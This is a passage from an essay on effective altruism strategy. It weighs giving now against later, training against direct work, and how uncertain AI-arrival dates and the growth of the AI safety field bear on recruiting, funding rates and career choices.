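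These limits mostly affect money. A volunteer who talks to friends about giving doesn't need a charity to have a vacancy. *Giving Now Currently Seems to Beat Giving Later* also warns that Giving What We Can might collapse if donors stopped supporting it while they saved, and it would then have learned nothing in the meantime. So an organisation may need steady funding even when it can't use a large sum quickly.

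Another objection was that the haste consideration seems to require borrowing. If recruiting grows at 41% a year, a donor who borrows $10,000 at 8% owes about $21,600 after ten years, but the money has produced recruiting worth $320,000. Hardly anyone borrows for this purpose. That might only be caution, because the donor alone owes the debt and the recruits may never appear. Some readers agreed that altruists who believed in such returns should borrow. But a donor who gives $10,000 this year instead of next year relies on the same estimate, with less at stake if it is wrong.

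### Skills

Career capital is 80,000 Hours' term for the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that let a person do more good later. In 2012 the organisation's blog published Wage's warning about years of study. The reasons for giving later in Wise's *Giving now vs. later* soon included the opposite advice, that young people should invest in themselves and their careers so that they can help more later. By 2020 Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, was treating both saving money to donate and taking a job that builds skills but has little immediate impact as forms of waiting.

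Whether training is worth the delay depends on how much it adds to later output and how much more early work is worth. Someone with forty working years might start now or train for three years first. If a year's work is worth the same whenever it happens, training has to raise output in the remaining 37 years by 40/37 − 1, or about 8%. The required increase rises quickly if work is worth less each year it is delayed.

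| Premium on work done a year earlier | Rise in yearly output needed to repay three years of training |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 25% | 95% |
| 41% (Wage's rate) | 183% |

At Wage's rate, the training has to make a person nearly three times as productive, and few courses do that. At 10%, about effective altruism's growth rate in 2018–2020, it has to raise their productivity by about a third. A degree that lets someone enter a profession could plausibly do that, but a general credential might not.

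The premium applies to work that compounds, such as recruiting. Someone who plans to treat patients or hand out bednets has no reason to value this year's work 41% above next year's, unless the need will soon pass. For that person the threshold is much closer to 8%, and Wage's advice about study is wrong in most cases. The threshold also falls for students who do something useful while they train. If they achieve a third of what they would have at work, the gain they need drops from 34% to 23% at the 10% premium, and from 183% to 122% at Wage's rate.

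The risk of losing motivation is a reason not to wait. Tomasik cites psychologists at Harvard who found that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change over the next ten years. He suggests discounting later years by the chance of having become disillusioned by then. If 5% of altruists give up each year, three years of training must raise output by 20% instead of 8% to be worthwhile, even with no premium on early work. Adding the 10% premium raises the figure to 55%. Donors can guard against losing motivation by putting money in a donor-advised fund, which commits it to charity before they choose a recipient, but they can't commit their future working years this way.

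People also learn at work. Tomasik thinks that direct activism is one of the best ways to learn about the world and that it makes burnout less likely, so he recommends acting now while setting aside plenty of time for study. Full-time training therefore has to add more to be worth the delay. If three years on the job would raise someone's later output by 10%, three years of training would have to raise it by 18% to do as well, or by 44% at the 10% premium.

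## AI safety and a deadline of unknown date

Wage's comparison of two lives holds only if we count the results on a fixed date. For AI safety, the work of preventing disasters from advanced AI, that date may be the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation as a whole.

Tomasik writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly any mental work that people can. An AGI might preserve its own goals and so lock in certain values permanently. Efforts to shape those values would then matter a great deal before AGI arrives and hardly at all afterwards. If AGI never comes, the efforts matter much less, so Tomasik thinks altruists can ignore that case. On this view, a movement's impact depends on how much support it has when AGI arrives.

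A one-step head start added 5.5% to the total of Tomasik's series when there was no deadline. If there is a deadline, the benefit depends on how far along the curve the movement is.

| AI arrives at step | Size without a head start | Size with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| 6 | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| 8 | 46 | 50 | 4 |
| 12 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The gain from a head start is whatever the movement would have added in the next step, so it is largest when growth is fastest and falls to zero when growth stops. Since nobody knows the date of the deadline, an altruist has to average over the possible dates. If steps 5, 8 and 12 are equally likely, the head start raises the movement's expected size at the deadline from 36.7 to 41.3, or 13%.

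The movement's size on the day AI arrives is a reasonable measure of its political support. But research accumulates, and someone who joins a week before that day will contribute almost none. If all the work up to the deadline counts, the head start still adds 49 units by step 12, or 15%.

A deadline also limits how long recruiting makes sense. Suppose an altruist takes N years to recruit an equal, and both then do direct work until AI arrives in year T. Together they work 2(T − N) years, compared with T years if the altruist had done direct work from the start. Recruiting is better if

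T > 2N.

If recruiting one person takes two years, as Wage assumes, it produces more total work than working directly only if AI is more than four years away. If it takes ten years, AI has to be more than twenty years away. If the recruit then needs three years of training, both thresholds rise by three years.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI arrives in three years and a four-in-five chance that it takes fifteen. If finding a recruit takes two years (N = 2), direct work yields an average of 12.6 years of work, and recruiting first yields 21.2. A year's work may be worth more if AI comes early, because fewer people will be working on the problem. For direct work to be the better choice, a year's work would have to be worth 44 times as much if AI comes early as if it comes late. If finding a recruit takes five years, it would have to be worth only about seven times as much.

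### Build first, research later

In a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord asked when work to reduce existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction, does the most good. The reason he gave for waiting was nearsightedness, meaning that distant threats are hard to see clearly. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that policy mattered more or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

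Ord weighed this against four reasons to start early:

- **Course setting:** a movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it turns sooner.
- **Self-improvement:** people and organisations can use a new skill for longer if they acquire it early.
- **Growth:** money earns returns and recruits find more recruits. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
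- **Serial depth:** some research has to happen in sequence, and adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

He was least sure about serial depth, since examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Ord advised putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. Money, influence and committed people are useful whichever risk turns out to matter. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that showed whether a risk was credible, attracted academics or helped with fundraising.

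The advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. Ord's median for transformative AI, which is a different threshold, is now 2038, 24 years after he wrote the essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. Ord's decade of building ended in 2024, which leaves fourteen years for specialist research if his median is right and six if Kokotajlo's is.

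In 2026 an EA Forum curator brought the essay back and asked whether the movement should have spent the decade building more funding, power, general expertise and community. One commenter thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and had repeatedly drawn people and money away from good sources of growth. Another wished it had invested in community growth like the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose careers for their impact. A third thought people who expect AI soon had too much influence on the discussion.

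Nearsightedness was a problem in 2014 because nobody could study the systems that most safety researchers now work on. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not appear until 2017. But the field is short of senior researchers who can train newcomers, and researchers gain the experience to do so by doing research. Some specific research in the building decade would therefore have been valuable for the mentors it produced, even if its findings had become obsolete.

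### How fast to spend

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, wrote that MIRI would "very likely take $10M today over $20M in five years". Tomasik calculates that this implies a discount rate of about 15% a year, or 10 percentage points more than shares would earn.

One of Soares's reasons was that AI safety would have more funding later. Tomasik replies that this alone doesn't justify hurrying. If the later money is guaranteed and early money doesn't change the course of events, giving $1 million now and $20 million later is much like giving $21 million later. He finds it more convincing that early donations may determine whether the later money comes, and that they could give MIRI more influence over the field by the time it does.

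Tomasik rejects 10% as a discount rate for altruism in general, because donors will still find other causes that need money once AI safety has enough, just as investors who miss one undervalued company can find another. Over thirty years, a 10% rate would make an early dollar worth 17 later ones, and Tomasik doubts that a dollar did 17 times as much good in 1970 as in 2000. MIRI closed its technical research in 2024 and turned to advocacy, a kind of change that a donor would expect from Ord's argument about nearsightedness.

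Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder with $4 billion. Each year the funder divides its money between research, influence over AI developers and savings. Research and influence have diminishing returns and can lose relevance, and influence also gets more expensive as competitors arrive. Together they determine how prepared the funder is. Leaving aside a discount for other catastrophes, the funder tries to maximise

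Σ P(AGI arrives in year t) × S(preparedness in year t),

where S is the chance that AGI goes well. S follows an S-shaped curve, so the first units of preparation achieve little, the middle ones a lot and the last ones little again. The model can also include a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI that lets the funder spend its savings in a final push.

The best schedules spent between 5% and 35% of capital a year over 2022–2030, when the AI safety community was spending at most 3%.

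| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The S-shaped curve explains why difficulty raises spending in the top row and lowers it in the others. If safety is hard and AGI is distant, a small budget achieves little now, so the funder saves until it can afford the steep part of the curve. If AGI is close, the funder has no time to save. In most cases the best schedule did only 5–15% better than a simple rule of spending each year's investment returns.

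In an earlier and simpler model, which allowed one decision per decade, the recommended spending never exceeded 5% a year, even with a median AGI date ten years away. Another version used labour in place of money. If the field has 1% of the labour it needs, building capacity returns 20% a year and the median date is 2050, the best plan in that version is for everyone to build capacity until 2050. This is an extreme form of Ord's advice, and it leaves no research done if AGI comes early. It is still the best plan in the model because a field with 1% of the people it needs would probably fail in that case anyway.

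When Cook and Corlouer published in October 2022, they named the FTX Foundation as a crucial funder, and FTX collapsed within weeks. Their earliest median date, 2030, is now four years away. They also treated labour mainly as something the funder buys, whereas people are now scarcer than money. About 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide handle AI safety funding, and they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack time to assess them. A funder without enough grantmakers can't reach 35% a year just by deciding to.

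### Planning without a date

Ord's 80% range for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred. He thinks plans should cover the whole range, and that people who work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

His example is a book, which takes about five years from planning to having an influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the deadline reduces the project's expected value by a fifth. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. He also expects AI safety to be more neglected now than later, which favours direct work today and can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

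The one-fifth figure fits a project that delivers its benefit all at once. A movement that takes five years to establish loses more, because AI also cuts short its later growth. Given Ord's median date, it has a 50% chance of getting seven years or less to grow. Growing at 25% a year, it would reach 4.8 times its starting size in seven years, and at 10% it would almost double.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much a person could achieve if AI research were fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. A later date would give the effective altruism community more time to grow. It has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and if that continued, its resources would multiply by 2.1 to 6.0 between 2027 and 2035. But governments and other donors would also have more time to act, so each unit of those resources might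 achieve less.

Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because a sudden transition could concentrate power in a few hands. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may well be able to make that larger cut in the 2027 case, because they can start immediately and few others can, so they should give more weight to early dates.

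Funders should give more weight to later deadlines. If automation comes in 2027, new projects can't hire and train people fast enough to use tens of billions of dollars, and recruiting students loses much of its value. A nearer deadline therefore weakens Wage's case for recruiting and strengthens the case for direct work by people who are ready to do it.

Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours gives similar advice about individual careers. He describes three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau that lasts decades, and thinks not everyone needs to bet on the earliest. A senior government official can affect policy now, but a new graduate may have far more influence in ten years and so has more reason to prepare for the later scenarios. Todd also thinks many people can move into AI risk work within months by taking a short course, completing a portfolio project and contacting employers directly. Operations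 and communications jobs are open to people without a technical background.

### The people AI safety needs

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people work full time on AI safety, 600 of them in technical roles. Its author counted 400 in 2022, which implies growth of 40% a year, close to Wage's rate, but some of the rise probably comes from a fuller list of organisations. A curve fitted to the number of technical staff since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year.

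The total is rough. One academic said it misses many university researchers, and a member of one listed centre thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 staff belonged in the count. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Published research has grown much faster. An automated count found nine papers on frontier AI safety in 2019 and 954 in 2026. Organisations and funders within the field backed only 150 of the 954, so most of the growth comes from researchers outside the movement. Some of them would presumably have taken up the subject without being recruited, which lowers the counterfactual impact of recruiting.

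AI safety also has no shortage of willing beginners. Research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice the whole field's estimated size a year earlier, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs one of these programmes, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors, which leads organisations to hire only those who need little supervision. Another beginner adds little if nobody can train them, so the field gains more from another mentor, who lets several beginners start.

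AI progress is also changing which skills are worth learning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed this length doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). At four months per doubling, the length would grow about 500-fold over a three-year degree, but would not quite double over a three-month fellowship.

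Models are weaker at judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Consistent with this, employers told MATS Research they expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who can choose research directions and direct AI systems. Experienced engineers already get more from AI tools because they notice when the code is badly designed.

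A deadline makes long training harder to justify even if the skills stay useful. To break even, three years of training must raise later output by 8% in a forty-year career, but by 33% if work counts only until AI arrives in twelve years, and by 150% if it arrives in five. Three months of training must raise output by only about 5% even in the five-year case.

Evidence from November 2026 makes the shorter periods more likely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. In *Updates from METR report* (2026),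 Davidson takes this as strong evidence for shorter timelines, but he is less sure that progress will keep accelerating after full automation, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it. If the chance of arrival within five years were two in five instead of Ord's one in five, a five-year project would keep 60% of its value instead of 80%.

AI may also supply some of the missing researchers. Forethought points out that once an AI can do a particular job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without searching for candidates. Money could then buy the labour that the field now has to recruit and train, which gives donors a reason to save some of their money. It also gives people a reason to learn to set research goals and check results, since those skills would let them direct many AI workers. But if AI research becomes fully automated by the end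 of 2027, Forethought expects little time to use such labour before AI far surpasses human ability. Donors who save for that period are relying on a slower transition, and would still need people ready to direct the work when it begins.
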